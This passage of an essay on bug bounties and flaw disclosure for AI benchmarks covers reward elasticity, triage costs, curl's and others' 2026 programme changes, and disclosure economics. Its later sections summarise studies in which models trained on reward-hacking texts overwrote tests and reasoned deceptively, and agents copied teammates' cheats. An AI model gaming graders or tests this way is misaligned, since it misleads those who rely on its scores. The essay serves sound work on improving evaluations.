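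Their estimate may also understate the effect of bounties, because companies may raise them when they are getting few reports. Sridhar and Ng corrected for this kind of reverse causation in two other variables, the number of new programmes and the time companies take to fix bugs, but not in the bounty itself. Google's study is stronger on this point because it follows a single large increase in rewards on a known date.

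At an elasticity of 0.2, raising all rewards would be poor value for a benchmark. Suppose a maintainer pays $500 a report and receives 20 reports a year, spending $10,000 in total. Doubling the reward would bring in four more reports and raise the total to $24,000, so each extra report would cost $3,500. That would be worth paying if the four reports revealed the most important flaws in the benchmark, but not if they only pointed out more typing errors.

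### More money or more people

Raising the reward is only one way to get more reports. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne and found that each person soon runs out of bugs to find in any one of them. If k is the number of bugs that someone has found in a programme, the chance of getting that far falls roughly as k^−1.85, while the total reward grows as k^1.40. Multiplying the two gives an expected payoff that changes as

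k^1.40 × k^−1.85 = k^−0.45

By a hacker's tenth bug in one programme, the expected payoff is about 35% of what it was for the first. To keep the payoff constant, a programme would have had to pay the hacker nearly three times as much by then as programmes actually did. Across all programmes, the payoff rises slightly, as k^0.19, so hackers do better by moving to another programme than by staying.

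Maillart and colleagues think this happens because each person has particular skills and habits, and so finds some bugs and misses others. A programme therefore gains more from new participants than from keeping its existing ones busy. In their data, a programme with twice as many participants received about 2.1 times as many valid reports.

Benchmarks probably work the same way. A chemist who has checked every chemistry question in a test can't do much more for a higher fee, but a biologist or a programmer might find new flaws. A maintainer with $10,000 might do better to advertise a modest bounty to people in five fields than to offer one large prize to the usual AI researchers.

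Reports to a typical programme peak soon after launch and then decline roughly as 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since launch. By that formula, a programme receives about 40% as many reports in its tenth week as in its first. Maillart and colleagues suggest drawing attention to major software updates, perhaps with a temporary increase in rewards. For benchmarks, the release of a much stronger AI model would be another good time to do this, since new models often expose flaws that older ones never reached.

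The two HackerOne studies reach different conclusions about whether new programmes take reports away from old ones. Maillart and colleagues estimate that each new launch reduced an existing programme's reports by a little over one that month. Sridhar and Ng found no significant effect. They also had data on private programmes and allowed for the possibility that companies join because existing programmes are doing well. But Ng worked at HackerOne, which has an interest in customers not worrying about competition from new programmes, and their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a small loss. The risk of losing reports to new programmes is probably greater for benchmarks with expert-level questions, because few people can check the answers.

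### What bug hunters say they want

If money had little influence on bug hunters, they would probably rank it low. For *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits*, Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023) asked 56 hunters to list everything that mattered to them, then asked 159 to rate the resulting 54 factors, and then interviewed 24.

Bug hunters rated money as the greatest benefit of bug hunting, closely followed by learning and then enjoyment. The researchers scored each benefit so that the chance of a hunter preferring one to another is its score divided by the sum of the two. Money scored 0.191 and learning 0.170, so a hunter would rate money above learning only about 53% of the time. Reputation ranked ninth of the ten benefits, ahead only of gifts such as T-shirts.

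Low elasticities therefore don't show that hunters are indifferent to money, because hunters who want a larger reward may still be unable to find more bugs or have no more spare time to look. Most hunters in the survey hunted for bugs part-time, and of the 115 who reported their bounty income, 90 earned less than $30,000 a year from it.

Hunters also consider how likely they are to be paid. When choosing between programmes, they cared more about the range of products they could test than the size of the reward. Their main complaints were slow or missing replies, followed by companies rating bugs as less serious than they did. A maintainer who ignores reports could therefore waste a generous bounty. One who accepts reports on the tasks, the grader and the test environment will probably attract more people than one who pays only for wrong answers.

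The survey's respondents may have described their motives inaccurately, and some may have preferred not to admit how much they care about reputation. But they ranked reputation low, which is a reason to doubt that public thanks alone would keep professional bug hunters searching.

### When somebody else pays more

Companies that offer bounties are competing with other buyers for software flaws. Brokers buy ways of exploiting flaws and resell them, and criminals may pay for them too. According to Wang and colleagues, brokers tend to offer far more than bounty programmes, often by orders of magnitude, but want a much narrower selection of bugs. Secuna, a security company, argues in a blog post that a bug has a different price for each willing buyer.

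Companies' bounties have grown but are seldom close to what a determined buyer might pay for the most valuable flaws. Secuna reports that Google paid $17.1 million to 747 researchers in 2025, an average of about $23,000 each, with a top reward of $250,000. Microsoft paid more than $20 million to 562 researchers between mid-2025 and mid-2026, with a top reward of $200,000.

Rival buyers may already affect which flaws people report to companies. Sridhar and Ng estimate that financial companies received about 2.3 fewer valid reports a month than companies in most other industries. They cite a theory from Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, that hackers report flaws to companies when the black market has little use for them. Stolen bank accounts are much easier to turn into money than stolen social media passwords. The gap could equally mean that banks have better security and fewer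 bugs to find, and the data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

If brokers pay ten times a company's bounty, doubling the bounty won't win over anyone willing to sell to brokers. It can still attract people who would never sell to a broker, and people who find flaws that brokers don't want. HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street*, a summary of work with economics and policy researchers from MIT and Harvard, concludes that price alone does not control this market. It recommends paying for tools that help people discover flaws, as a more efficient way to deplete attackers' stockpiles of flaws. HackerOne sells bounty programmes, so this advice goes somewhat against its interest.

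A secret flaw in a benchmark would mainly interest a developer that wanted a higher score, but that developer has good reasons not to buy it. The seller could later reveal the purchase, which would embarrass the developer more than a low score would. The developer could also search for flaws itself. If an AI audit of a 500-task benchmark costs about $144, as BenchGuard's prices suggest, no sensible developer would pay an outsider $50,000 for a flaw the audit would find.

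Private tests are different, because a developer can't audit questions it can't see. Leaked answers to a respected private test might be worth a great deal, and the people able to sell them would be the test's own staff and contractors. A bounty would be a poor defence against such a sale. Paying those people properly and limiting who can see the whole test would probably work better.

### Credit for academic critics

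For the academics who find flaws in evaluations, a paper may be worth more than a bounty. Suppose an accepted paper is worth $40,000 to a young researcher's career, one submission in four succeeds, and writing it takes $5,000 worth of time. Trying to publish is then worth an average of $5,000 after subtracting that time. In the earlier example, that would cut the bounty needed to make a search worthwhile from $8,000 to $3,000.

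Researchers in machine learning have received little of this credit. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) describes a researcher who discovered that a much-discussed training method had looked good only because its competitor was badly tuned. The researcher thought the field would not value a paper about this and never documented it outside Twitter. Another critic's article in the online journal *Distill* received 2% as many citations as the paper it criticized.

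Conferences, where most of the field's important papers appear, also have few ways to correct the record. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the largest ones generally can't force anyone to withdraw a paper and have no process for attaching corrections to it. They propose that conferences create a "Refutations and Critiques" track, with these features:

- Reviewers would judge whether a critique is rigorous, constructive and important, and would reject mere nitpicking.
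- The criticised authors would have a chance to respond and probably a special role in the review.
- The conference would link each accepted critique to the original paper.

One objection to a track for critiques is that good ones can already get into the main conference. Some do, and one won an award, but Schaeffer and colleagues say that reviewers often don't care about the work under criticism or have ties to it. A more worrying objection is that the track could reward hostile or mistaken attacks. In one example they give, critics of a defence against manipulated images later found errors in their own experiments and had to revise their claims. A response from the original authors would catch some of these mistakes before publication.

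Schaeffer and colleagues published their proposal at NeurIPS 2025, one of the field's largest conferences. NeurIPS had already set up a dedicated track for datasets and benchmarks in 2021, partly because researchers had too little incentive to work on them. It reports that the track has grown consistently.

NeurIPS renamed the track Evaluations & Datasets for 2026 and widened its scope. It now explicitly welcomes papers that mainly criticise or stress-test an evaluation, and they don't have to introduce a new model or beat an earlier result. Accepted papers appear in the conference's proceedings, and NeurIPS says it aims for reviews as strict as those for the main track. This gives people who audit benchmarks most of the credit that Schaeffer and colleagues wanted for critics.

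NeurIPS also made the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which encourages researchers to repeat published work, an official track for 2026. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* acknowledges that the field's usual standard of novelty does not easily reward such studies, and says a careful failure to reproduce a result is as valuable as a success. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* also invites stress tests of benchmarks. But the journal TMLR must first accept a paper, and the paper is not part of the NeurIPS proceedings, so it may earn somewhat less credit.

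Neither call includes a commitment to link a critique to the work it criticises, so someone who downloads a faulty benchmark could still miss the paper that exposes its flaws. The 2026 conference opens in Sydney on 6 December, so it is too early to know whether the changes have led more people to look for flaws.

Rewarding critics with publications can also delay repairs, because a researcher who needs a paper has a reason to keep quiet about a flaw until the paper is ready. Authors who met this year's May deadline for the evaluations track heard back in late September, and a cautious author might have waited until then to tell the maintainer. A maintainer could shorten the wait by confirming in writing who reported a flaw and when, so that the finder could report it early without losing credit.

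## Whether maintainers can afford to check the reports

Whoever receives a report of a flaw has to decide whether it is valid, new and serious, which security teams call triage. When looking for flaws took days of skilled work, few people sent in a report without good grounds. Now anyone can ask an AI model to look for mistakes in a program or a textbook and submit whatever it produces, but a person usually still has to check each report.

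If checking a report costs t and a share v of all reports is valid, the maintainer spends t/v to find each valid report. At $100 a check, that is $667 when 15% of reports are valid and $2,000 when 5% are. Repeats raise the cost of finding a new flaw. If 15% of reports are valid but two thirds of those describe known flaws, each new flaw also costs $2,000 to find.

The people who send the reports don't pay for the checks. Suppose an AI tool writes a report for 50 cents, and one report in 100 earns a $200 reward. The sender makes an average profit of $1.50 per report, while the maintainer spends $10,000 on checks for each valid one. Small rewards look like especially poor value for the maintainer. Under the price list proposed earlier, a report of a false failure in a single task earns $100. If only 5% of such reports were valid, the checks for each valid one would cost 20 times as much as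 the reward.

### Four overloaded programmes

The free program curl transfers data over the internet and runs on billions of phones, cars and other devices. In April 2019 the curl project began offering bounties for vulnerabilities through HackerOne, with money from a separate project, the Internet Bug Bounty. The rewards totaled just over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, or about $1,150 each. In January 2026 curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, announced that the bounty would end on the last day of the month. More than 15% of reports used to describe real vulnerabilities, but from the start of 2025 the share was below 5%.

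If each check cost $100, checking enough reports to find one real vulnerability would by then have cost more than the average reward for it. The donors covered the rewards, but curl's own team had to check the reports. Anyone who funds a bounty for a benchmark should therefore budget for both rewards and checking.

Stenberg suspected that the money attracted the bad reports. Submissions dried up in February, but curl had also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, the site that hosts its code. It returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards, and reports soon arrived at about double the rate of 2025. These reports were good. Stenberg wrote in April that the confirmed share was back to 15–16% and that many of the other reports identified ordinary bugs. When someone asked what curl had done differently, Stenberg, posting as bagder, replied that curl had changed nothing and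 the tools had changed.

Ending a bounty evidently doesn't guarantee fewer reports. Offering one doesn't always cause a surge, either. Ruby, Node and Rails, open-source projects that also paid bounties, saw no meaningful increase in reports while curl's were rising sharply.

Better reports also meant more work for curl's team, which by early summer was getting more than one report a day. If curl received 15 reports a month in 2025 and 30 in 2026, and each cost $100 to check, the checking cost per valid report would fall from $2,000 to $667, but the monthly cost of checking would double from $1,500 to $3,000. The number of valid reports would rise from fewer than one a month to four or five, and for each of these the team has to write a fix, work out which versions are affected and publish a warning. If that takes another $1,000 worth of time per valid report, the total monthly cost would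 rise from $2,250 to $7,500.

The curl team stopped taking vulnerability reports throughout July, except from customers with paid support contracts. Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, reports that no emergency occurred and that the maintainers went back to work they enjoyed, but concedes that nobody yet knows whether attackers benefited. In September an Anthropic employee reported curl's first high-severity flaw since 2023, which could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. The team confirmed it within hours and brought forward its next release, whereas a similar report sent on 1 July would have waited a month.

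GitHub runs a bounty for flaws in its own products. In May, it described a sharp increase in submissions that showed no real effect on security, and said it wanted to avoid shutting the programme down, as some others had done with theirs. On 27 July, it split the programme into a public tier and an invitation-only tier. The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026) reports that the public reward for a critical flaw fell from $20,000–$30,000 or more to a flat $10,000, while researchers in the invitation-only tier can earn at least $30,000. GitHub (2026) intends the public tier to remain a way for newcomers to reach the invitation-only one.

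On 1 October Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source bounty, one of the two programmes that Google's researchers had used as a stable comparison for 2024. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, quotes the company as blaming "a significant rise in automated submissions, the vast majority of which are not valid". Google could surely have hired more reviewers, so even a rich company may decide that checking bad reports isn't worth the money. Google pointed researchers to its other programmes, including one that pays for security improvements to the code.

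The computer scientist Donald Knuth has welcomed corrections to his books for more than 50 years. The first reader to find an error in certain books receives a credit of $2.56 at an imaginary bank, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #7* (2026). In *Moratorium*, Knuth (2026) says he can't look at reports sent after 25 November until he has posted an updated list of known errors for the book in question. He insists on verifying every correction himself, and writes that "the amount of available time is now less than zero". He judged from a random sample that the vast majority of recent reports repeated errors other readers had already sent in. The $2.56 credit seems very unlikely to have caused this, so a maintainer who pays nothing could have the same trouble.

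| Programme | Main difficulty | Response in 2026 | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| curl | Invalid reports, then a surge of good ones | No rewards after January; no reports in July | Open since 3 August, without rewards |
| GitHub | Reports with no real effect on security | Lower public rewards, higher ones by invitation | Open |
| Google's open-source bounty | Invalid automated reports | No product vulnerabilities from 1 October | Still paused; update promised by the end of March 2027 |
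| Knuth's books | Repeats | No reading of reports sent after 25 November | Still paused for every book |

Reopening has not ended curl's difficulties. Since 26 October the project has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where anyone can help assess them. Stenberg admits that this gives attackers more time to exploit those flaws and that each report takes as much work as before, but the project hopes more people will share that work. Curl still offers no rewards.

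### Rules that discourage bad reports

Other programmes have made reports harder to submit. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) describes rules that bounty platforms and individual programmes have adopted since 2023.

Maintainers most often demand a proof of concept, a working demonstration of the flaw. GitHub requires one, and Stenberg asks for a script that triggers the problem because curl's developers otherwise have to write it themselves. But this rule can shut out real findings. When the security company GitGuardian reported leaked private keys, reviewers closed the reports without payment because they wanted proof that GitGuardian could have obtained only by attacking the affected systems.

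The platform Cantina takes a deposit with each report, which it keeps if the report is spam and returns if the finder made an honest mistake. In the example of the 50-cent reports, a $5 deposit would turn the sender's average profit of $1.50 into a loss of $3.45. Stenberg has so far rejected an entry fee for curl, partly because international payments are a nuisance to handle and partly because some people with real findings would stay away. Someone who has noticed one wrong answer in a benchmark and expects at most $100 for reporting it might well not bother if they had to pay a deposit first.

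Immunefi limits newly registered researchers to one report a day until they have earned their first reward. A cap like this doesn't hinder someone with a single flaw to report, but it stops a newcomer from submitting 100 AI-written reports in an afternoon.

Some programmes screen researchers by their track record instead. Node.js turns away newcomers who have no HackerOne score from past reports, and Sherlock doesn't pay people who have too few valid reports or too low a share of them. This would work badly for benchmarks at present, because hardly anyone has a record of reporting evaluation flaws. Most of curl's reports come from people who had not reported to it before, and the HackerOne data suggested that a programme gains more from new participants than from existing ones. If benchmarks shared a record of valid reports, maintainers could use it to decide whose reports to read first,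 without turning anyone away.

### When the rules do more harm than good

All these rules take up researchers' time or money, but they don't affect attackers, who never submit reports. Oyama and colleagues add this asymmetry to Gal-Or and colleagues' model of the race to find a flaw. In the extended model, researchers join until the last one's expected gain from searching just covers the cost of complying with the rules.

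The vendor's expected cost is

K × (m × A × L + n × R × b) + β × n × e

As before, K is the chance that a serious flaw exists, m and n are the numbers of attackers and researchers, L is the damage from an attack, and b is the bounty. A and R are the chances that any one attacker or researcher, respectively, finds the flaw first, and e is how hard each researcher searches. The new term is β, the cost of triage for each unit of searching. It combines the cost of checking a report with the number of reports each unit of searching produces, so it would rise if AI led people to send more reports for the same effort.

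In the main example there are ten attackers. Stricter rules raise the cost of taking part by about 36%, and the number of researchers falls from 25.8 to 8.8 (the model allows fractions). Those who stay search about 17% harder because they have fewer rivals, but total effort still drops from 9.25 units to 3.68. Attackers win more often. Even after subtracting the bounties it no longer has to pay, the vendor is worse off by 1.18 units of money before counting any savings on triage. Those savings are β times the fall in effort, so the rules break even when

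β = 1.18 / (9.25 − 3.68) ≈ 0.21

Below that threshold, the rules hurt the vendor, and above it they help. The threshold can't be converted directly into dollars per report, and it changes with the assumptions. If a successful attack does a third as much damage, the threshold falls to about 0.12. If an attack does more than three times as much damage, the threshold rises to 0.85, though in that case the stricter rules have driven every researcher away. Vendors that would lose more from an attack therefore have less reason to adopt such rules.

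A platform that tracks success per researcher could easily miss the harm, because in the example each remaining researcher's chance of finding the flaw first rises from 1.7% to 2.3% after the change.

These results assume that the vendor keeps its bounty fixed when the rules change. In the main example, a vendor that adjusts its bounty never gains from stricter rules, because it can discourage researchers more cheaply by paying less. It may gain if people would take part without a reward. This is roughly the situation of curl and most benchmarks, which have no bounty to cut.

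Oyama and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out worthless reports, which is a large gap because the rules exist mainly to stop them. In the model, rules save money only by driving away people who would have done useful searching. Real rules also deter spam, which makes them more attractive than the threshold suggests. The model also makes the doubtful assumption that researchers and attackers look for the same flaws. This is often false in software, but may be closer to true for a benchmark with a few hundred tasks and one grader.

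Oyama and colleagues also offer a test that a vendor can apply afterwards. The rules definitely helped if the money saved on triage and bounties exceeds the fall in valid serious reports times L, the damage a missed flaw would do if exploited. For example, a benchmark's maintainers might save $10,000 and receive two fewer serious reports. If L is $4,000, the rules were worth it. If L is $100,000, the test is inconclusive, because exploiters might never have found those two flaws.

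### What it takes to check a claim about a benchmark

Checking a reported software vulnerability can take an expert hours. In May someone scanned curl's code with Mythos, an Anthropic model, and the report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. curl's security team spent several hours on them and accepted one. Three others were behaviour that curl's documentation already described, and the fifth was an ordinary bug.

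Many claims about benchmarks are much easier to settle because the maintainer already has a grader. If someone claims that the grader accepts an empty answer, the maintainer can submit one and see. If someone claims that a task is impossible, running the reference solution and seeing it fail may be enough. Disputes over what a question means or which answer is correct need someone who knows the subject. The following costs are guesses, with time valued at $100 an hour.

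| Claim | How to check it | Cost of a check | Cost per valid report if 15% are valid | If 5% are valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The grader accepts an answer that doesn't do the task | Rerun the grader and read a short submission | $5 | $33 | $100 |
| Nobody can complete the task as set | Run the reference solution | $5 | $33 | $100 |
| The grader rejects a working solution | A programmer compares the solution, the description and the tests | $50 | $333 | $1,000 |
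| The reference answer is wrong | Three experts spend an hour each | $300 | $2,000 | $6,000 |

A proof-of-concept rule therefore suits false passes well. The finder would upload a submission in the format that the benchmark's own software accepts. A program would run each submission and discard any that didn't pass, so people would read only the rest. The maintainer should run submissions on an isolated machine, since a stranger's could contain malicious code. Oyama and colleagues say that a filter that removes only worthless reports is better than any general barrier but hard to build. For false passes, the maintainer has already built most of that filter.

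A passing submission proves the reported flaw only if it doesn't do the task, so someone still has to check that. The check takes seconds for an empty file and perhaps an hour for 2,000 lines of code. Maintainers should ask for the shortest submission that shows the flaw.

Reports of wrong reference answers should not have to meet the same requirement. A chemist who knows that an answer is wrong may not be able to program, and running the grader would not demonstrate the error. A sentence explaining the error and a published source should be enough, even though these reports take the most work to check.

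### What a small team could take on

Suppose an academic team can spare four hours a week, worth $400. If reports arrived at curl's rate of about one a day, checking a week's reports would cost $35 if they all concerned graders that accept bad answers, $350 if they all concerned rejected solutions, and $2,100 if they all concerned disputed expert answers. The last figure is over five times what the team can afford.

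Such a team could safely invite reports of false passes, broken tasks and leaked files, provided the finder supplies a way to reproduce the problem. It could also accept a claim that the tests contradict the description if the finder points to the conflicting lines. For everything else, it should say that it will acknowledge reports but can't promise a decision.

Maintainers can handle many repeat reports automatically. People who run similar AI tools on the same benchmark will tend to flag the same tasks, so a maintainer who has already audited the benchmark can match new reports against the audit's results. Publishing a list of known false failures would also save people from reporting them again, as Knuth hopes his lists will. An AI model could do the matching and draft a first assessment, but automated audits raise too many false alarms for a maintainer to accept a claim based only on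 a model's assessment.

Maintainers could post disputed answers on an ordinary capability test to a public page like curl's, where any specialist can comment. Publicity does little harm here because a developer gains nothing by exploiting a false failure. But volunteers may not turn up, and some who do may work for labs whose scores depend on the outcome. Commenters should have to name their employer, and someone without a model on the leaderboard should decide.

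If the experts can't agree on a question, the cheapest solution is to drop it. Losing 50 of 2,500 questions would hardly weaken a benchmark. But labs would then have a reason to challenge only the questions their own models fail, and dropping those would inflate their scores just as one-sided corrections do. To limit this, the experts could review an unchallenged question for every challenged one, at double the cost.

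An academic team can do little to check a claim that a model learned the answers in training. The lab could check most easily because it has the training data, but it has a reason not to find anything. A government institute or an embedded evaluator with access to the model would be a better judge. Institutes such as CAISI and AISI are also well placed to review reports about tests for dangerous capabilities, since they employ specialists who can handle sensitive questions. Missing a serious flaw in such a test could do great harm, and by Oyama and colleagues' reasoning that is a strong argument against deposits or track-record rules for these reports. The institute should instead have enough staff to read every report.

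Several benchmarks could share a panel to settle the remaining disputes over expert answers. Perhaps the same third party that judges reports and holds the prize money could run it. At $300 a dispute, settling 100 disputes a year would cost $30,000, or $3,000 for each of ten benchmarks. A funder could add each benchmark's share to the grant that pays for writing its questions.

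## Whether publishing a flaw does more to repair or to spread it

When curl's team discusses minor flaws in public, it gets help from strangers but also shows attackers where to look. Anyone who confirms a flaw in an AI evaluation faces a similar trade-off. Publishing the flaw pressures the maintainer and warns people who rely on the scores, but it may also teach developers, or their models, how to cheat. Economists have studied this trade-off in software since the 2000s, and some of their results apply to evaluations.

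### Setting a deadline

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a body such as CERT/CC that decides how long to keep a flaw secret, and a vendor that decides when to release a patch. A quick patch costs the vendor more to make, and the vendor bears only part of its users' losses from attacks, so without pressure it usually takes longer than would be best overall. The threat of publication can make the vendor release a patch sooner.

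A simplified version with invented numbers shows how. Suppose that finishing a patch in t weeks costs the vendor $160,000/t. Users lose $1,000 a week while the flaw is secret, because a few attackers find it on their own, and $10,000 a week if it is public and still has no patch. The vendor bears a fifth of these losses. If nobody ever publishes the flaw, the vendor minimises

160,000/t + 200t

and releases the patch after about 28 weeks. Counting all of the users' losses, the best time would be about 13 weeks.

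If CERT/CC announces that it will publish after 13 weeks, the vendor finishes its fix just in time. Missing the deadline would raise the vendor's own losses from $200 to $2,000 a week, more than it could save by working more slowly.

| Policy | When the patch arrives | Total cost to vendor and users |
|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | Week 9 | $107,000 |
| Publish after 13 weeks | Week 13 | $25,000 |
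| Never publish | Week 28 | $34,000 |

Publishing immediately gets the flaw patched fastest but has the worst outcome, because users are exposed for nine weeks to every attacker who reads about it. The best deadline gets shorter the more often attackers find the flaw on their own. If the secret flaw cost users $5,000 a week instead of $1,000, the best deadline would fall from 13 weeks to about nine.

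Arora and colleagues also find that giving a vendor more time doesn't always lead to a better patch. When some users can protect themselves without a patch, for example by switching off a faulty feature, the flaw should become public sooner. Earlier disclosure can raise total losses, since users without a workaround are exposed for longer. Most people who rely on benchmarks have a workaround. A buyer, for example, can ignore a score as soon as they learn it is unreliable.

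Software vendors release patches faster once a flaw is public. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) studied how long patches took, using records from CERT/CC and the security site SecurityFocus. After a flaw was published, the vendor was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. For example, if a vendor had a 2% chance of releasing a patch on any given day, publication would raise that chance to about 5% and cut the average remaining wait from 50 days to 20.

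Vendors also responded faster to severe flaws, and open-source projects responded faster than closed-source companies. Vendors were slower when someone other than CERT/CC disclosed the flaw. This modestly supports having a recognised coordinator for benchmarks, because maintainers may find an anonymous post easier to ignore.

The flaws that became public early may have differed from the rest in ways the records don't capture, so the estimate may overstate how much publication sped up repairs. The study also measures only how quickly vendors repaired their products. Whether the faster repairs made up for the extra attacks depends largely on how many attackers would have found the flaws without publication.

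### How often two people find the same flaw

Keeping a flaw secret protects everyone if nobody else is going to find it, but if others will find it within weeks, secrecy only protects the advantage of those who already know. Two American studies from 2017 produced quite different estimates of how often a second party independently finds a known flaw, which researchers call rediscovery.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a report for the research organisation RAND, analyses a private collection of more than 200 exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw. The collection covered 2002 to 2016, and its owners had kept many of the flaws secret. Outsiders found and disclosed 0.87% of the flaws in a typical 90-day period, 5.76% in a typical year and 40% over the whole 14 years. An exploit lasted 6.9 years on average.

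In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) instead counted how often different parties reported the same flaw to the software's maintainers. They examined more than 2,600 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, and found a second report for 12.7% of them. The rate was 10.8% for Google's Chrome browser (195 of 1,798 flaws), 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for the Android operating system (77 of 352). For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the second reports came within a month of the first.

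The gap arises partly because the studies asked different questions. *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities* (Herr and Schneier, 2017) explains that the RAND study looked at how well an intelligence agency's private stock of flaws would survive discovery by the public, while its own analysis looked at discovery by any second party. People who report Chrome flaws to Google tend to search the same product at the same time, often with similar tools. Ablon and Bogart suspect that private collectors look for different flaws and use different techniques. Automatic testing, for instance, often finds different flaws than an expert does by reading code.

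The private collection also consisted of flaws that someone had turned into working exploits. Herr and colleagues included serious flaws that might be hard to use in an attack, some of which may be easier to find.

Both estimates probably understate the danger. Herr and colleagues could count repeat reports only until a patch came out, since hardly anyone reports a flaw the vendor has already fixed. Ablon and Bogart could count a rediscovery only if it became public. Neither study would include a criminal who found the same flaw and told nobody.

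A benchmark flaw that the maintainer is repairing is more like a reported Chrome flaw than an intelligence agency's secret, because at least one outsider has already found it and others are likely to be searching in the same place. The chance that a Chrome flaw would be reported a second time within a month was 6.9%. That is low enough to justify some secrecy while the vendor prepares a patch, but the figure predates AI models that could do much of the searching.

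### What happens when searching is cheap

Automated tools had already complicated the estimates in 2017. In the first version of their study, Herr and colleagues put the rediscovery rate at 15% to 20%. They lowered it after discovering that some of the Chrome duplicates came from Google's own automatic tester reporting the same flaw more than once. They still counted flaws that both the tester and an outsider found, and argued that attackers are more likely to rediscover flaws when a tool is widely available.

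Cheap AI searches should therefore raise both rates. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, all equally easy to find, and the public finds 57 of them each year. The public then has a 5.7% chance of finding any particular secret flaw within a year. If AI lets the public find 570 a year, the chance is 57%. Real flaws vary a lot in how hard they are to find, so the public would find the easy ones almost at once, while a few of the hardest might stay hidden for years.

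The RAND figure may rise more, since it was low partly because private and public searchers worked in different ways. If both now use the same few AI models, they will probably find more of the same flaws.

Tests of AI auditing tools give a rough idea of how readily flaws in public benchmarks can now be rediscovered. BenchGuard in effect rediscovered 83% of the issues that experts had identified in BIXBench, and Auto Benchmark Audit rediscovered 67% of those that Terminal-Bench's maintainers had fixed. Many of these were false failures, which nobody gains by exploiting, but BenchJack had similar success with false passes.

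Keeping a flaw secret gains very little time at those rates. Publishing it also helps a dishonest developer less than it used to, because a developer who can search a 500-task benchmark for flaws at a cost of about $144 has little need for someone else's report.

When flaws become easier to find, repairs can fall behind. As curl's maintainers found, valid reports can arrive faster than maintainers can deal with them, so a shorter disclosure deadline may just mean that more flaws become public before anyone has fixed them. Herr and colleagues suggest that when two flaws are equally severe, vendors should first patch the one that others are more likely to find. A benchmark's maintainers could do this by running a standard AI audit and starting with the flaws it flags.

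### Models can learn from published flaws

Publishing a software flaw informs attackers. The models being tested may also learn about a published benchmark flaw, because labs train them on text from the web.

In the Anthropic experiment *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues (2025) tested whether training a model on text about cheating could change its behaviour. They had a language model write two sets of documents, one describing Anthropic's Claude as often gaming its rewards and the other as never doing so. The documents discussed this behaviour without demonstrating it.

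The researchers continued training models on one set or the other, then briefly trained them with rewards only for correct formatting. Models trained on the first set flattered users more, reasoned deceptively more often and occasionally tried to overwrite the tests in coding tasks. Models trained on the second set did these things less or showed no change. When the researchers used follow-up training closer to what labs do before a release, the overwriting and deceptive reasoning disappeared, but a slightly higher rate of reward hacking remained.

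This is a drawback of publication, but probably a small one for an ordinary flaw report. The documents in the experiment made claims about the model's character, and the researchers trained the model on them in bulk. A note that a grader accepts empty files makes no such claim. News stories about models that cheat are more like those documents than a maintainer's list of repairs is.

A working exploit is more worrying, because a model could learn the method. OpenAI found that models could reproduce some of SWE-bench Verified's published fixes word for word, and they may be able to memorise published cheats too. Taking an exploit down later wouldn't remove it from models already trained on it. Maintainers should therefore describe the flaw and publish the repaired code, but share any ready-made exploit only with people who need it to check the repair.

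Cheating can also spread without training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments in which about 20,000 AI agents, based on six frontier models, could see what other agents had done. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. The cheating carried over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

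Rejecting a teammate's cheat did little to deter Vaid's agents from cheating. By analogy, agents could still learn to cheat from a report that describes a loophole, even if it adds that the maintainers disqualified everyone who used it. But Vaid's agents were watching teammates, and an agent that finds a bug report on the web may react differently. Evaluators can reduce the risk while keeping the report public by blocking web access during the test, or at least filtering out pages about the benchmark.

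### Corrections that leak answers and scores that outlive them

Publishing a repair can also make a benchmark less reliable, because maintainers usually show that a reference answer was wrong by giving the right one. Suppose they correct 40 answers in a 500-question benchmark, and a model that could have solved 20 of those 40 questions later trains on the corrections. It now gets all 40 right, and its score rises by four percentage points without any improvement in its ability. The maintainers could avoid this by publishing only the affected question numbers and regrading models' answers themselves, or by replacing the questions.

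If a benchmark's maintainers fix a flaw without telling anyone, the scores that labs have already published remain uncorrected, and readers may compare old scores with new ones without knowing that the test changed. A quiet software fix, by contrast, makes every user who installs the update safer.

Publishing a flaw in a benchmark does some good even when the benchmark can't be repaired, because buyers and journalists can stop relying on it. In software, by contrast, news of a flaw that nobody can patch helps attackers most. Publishing early also limits how far a false score spreads, which matters because corrections rarely reach every place a score has appeared.

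### Open procedures and secret questions

The usual compromise is to publish how a test works and keep the questions secret. Esposito and Zhang give an economic argument for it. In their model, a question's power to tell good systems from better ones is

φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

where θ is the question's difficulty and c is the ability of the best models. The function φ is largest when the two match, because a question that every model passes or every model fails reveals nothing. The last term, z, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the question has leaked or become a target for optimisation. A question with z = 0.4 has lost 40% of its power.

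The validity of the whole benchmark, B, then changes from one period to the next:

B(next) = (1 − δ) × B + A

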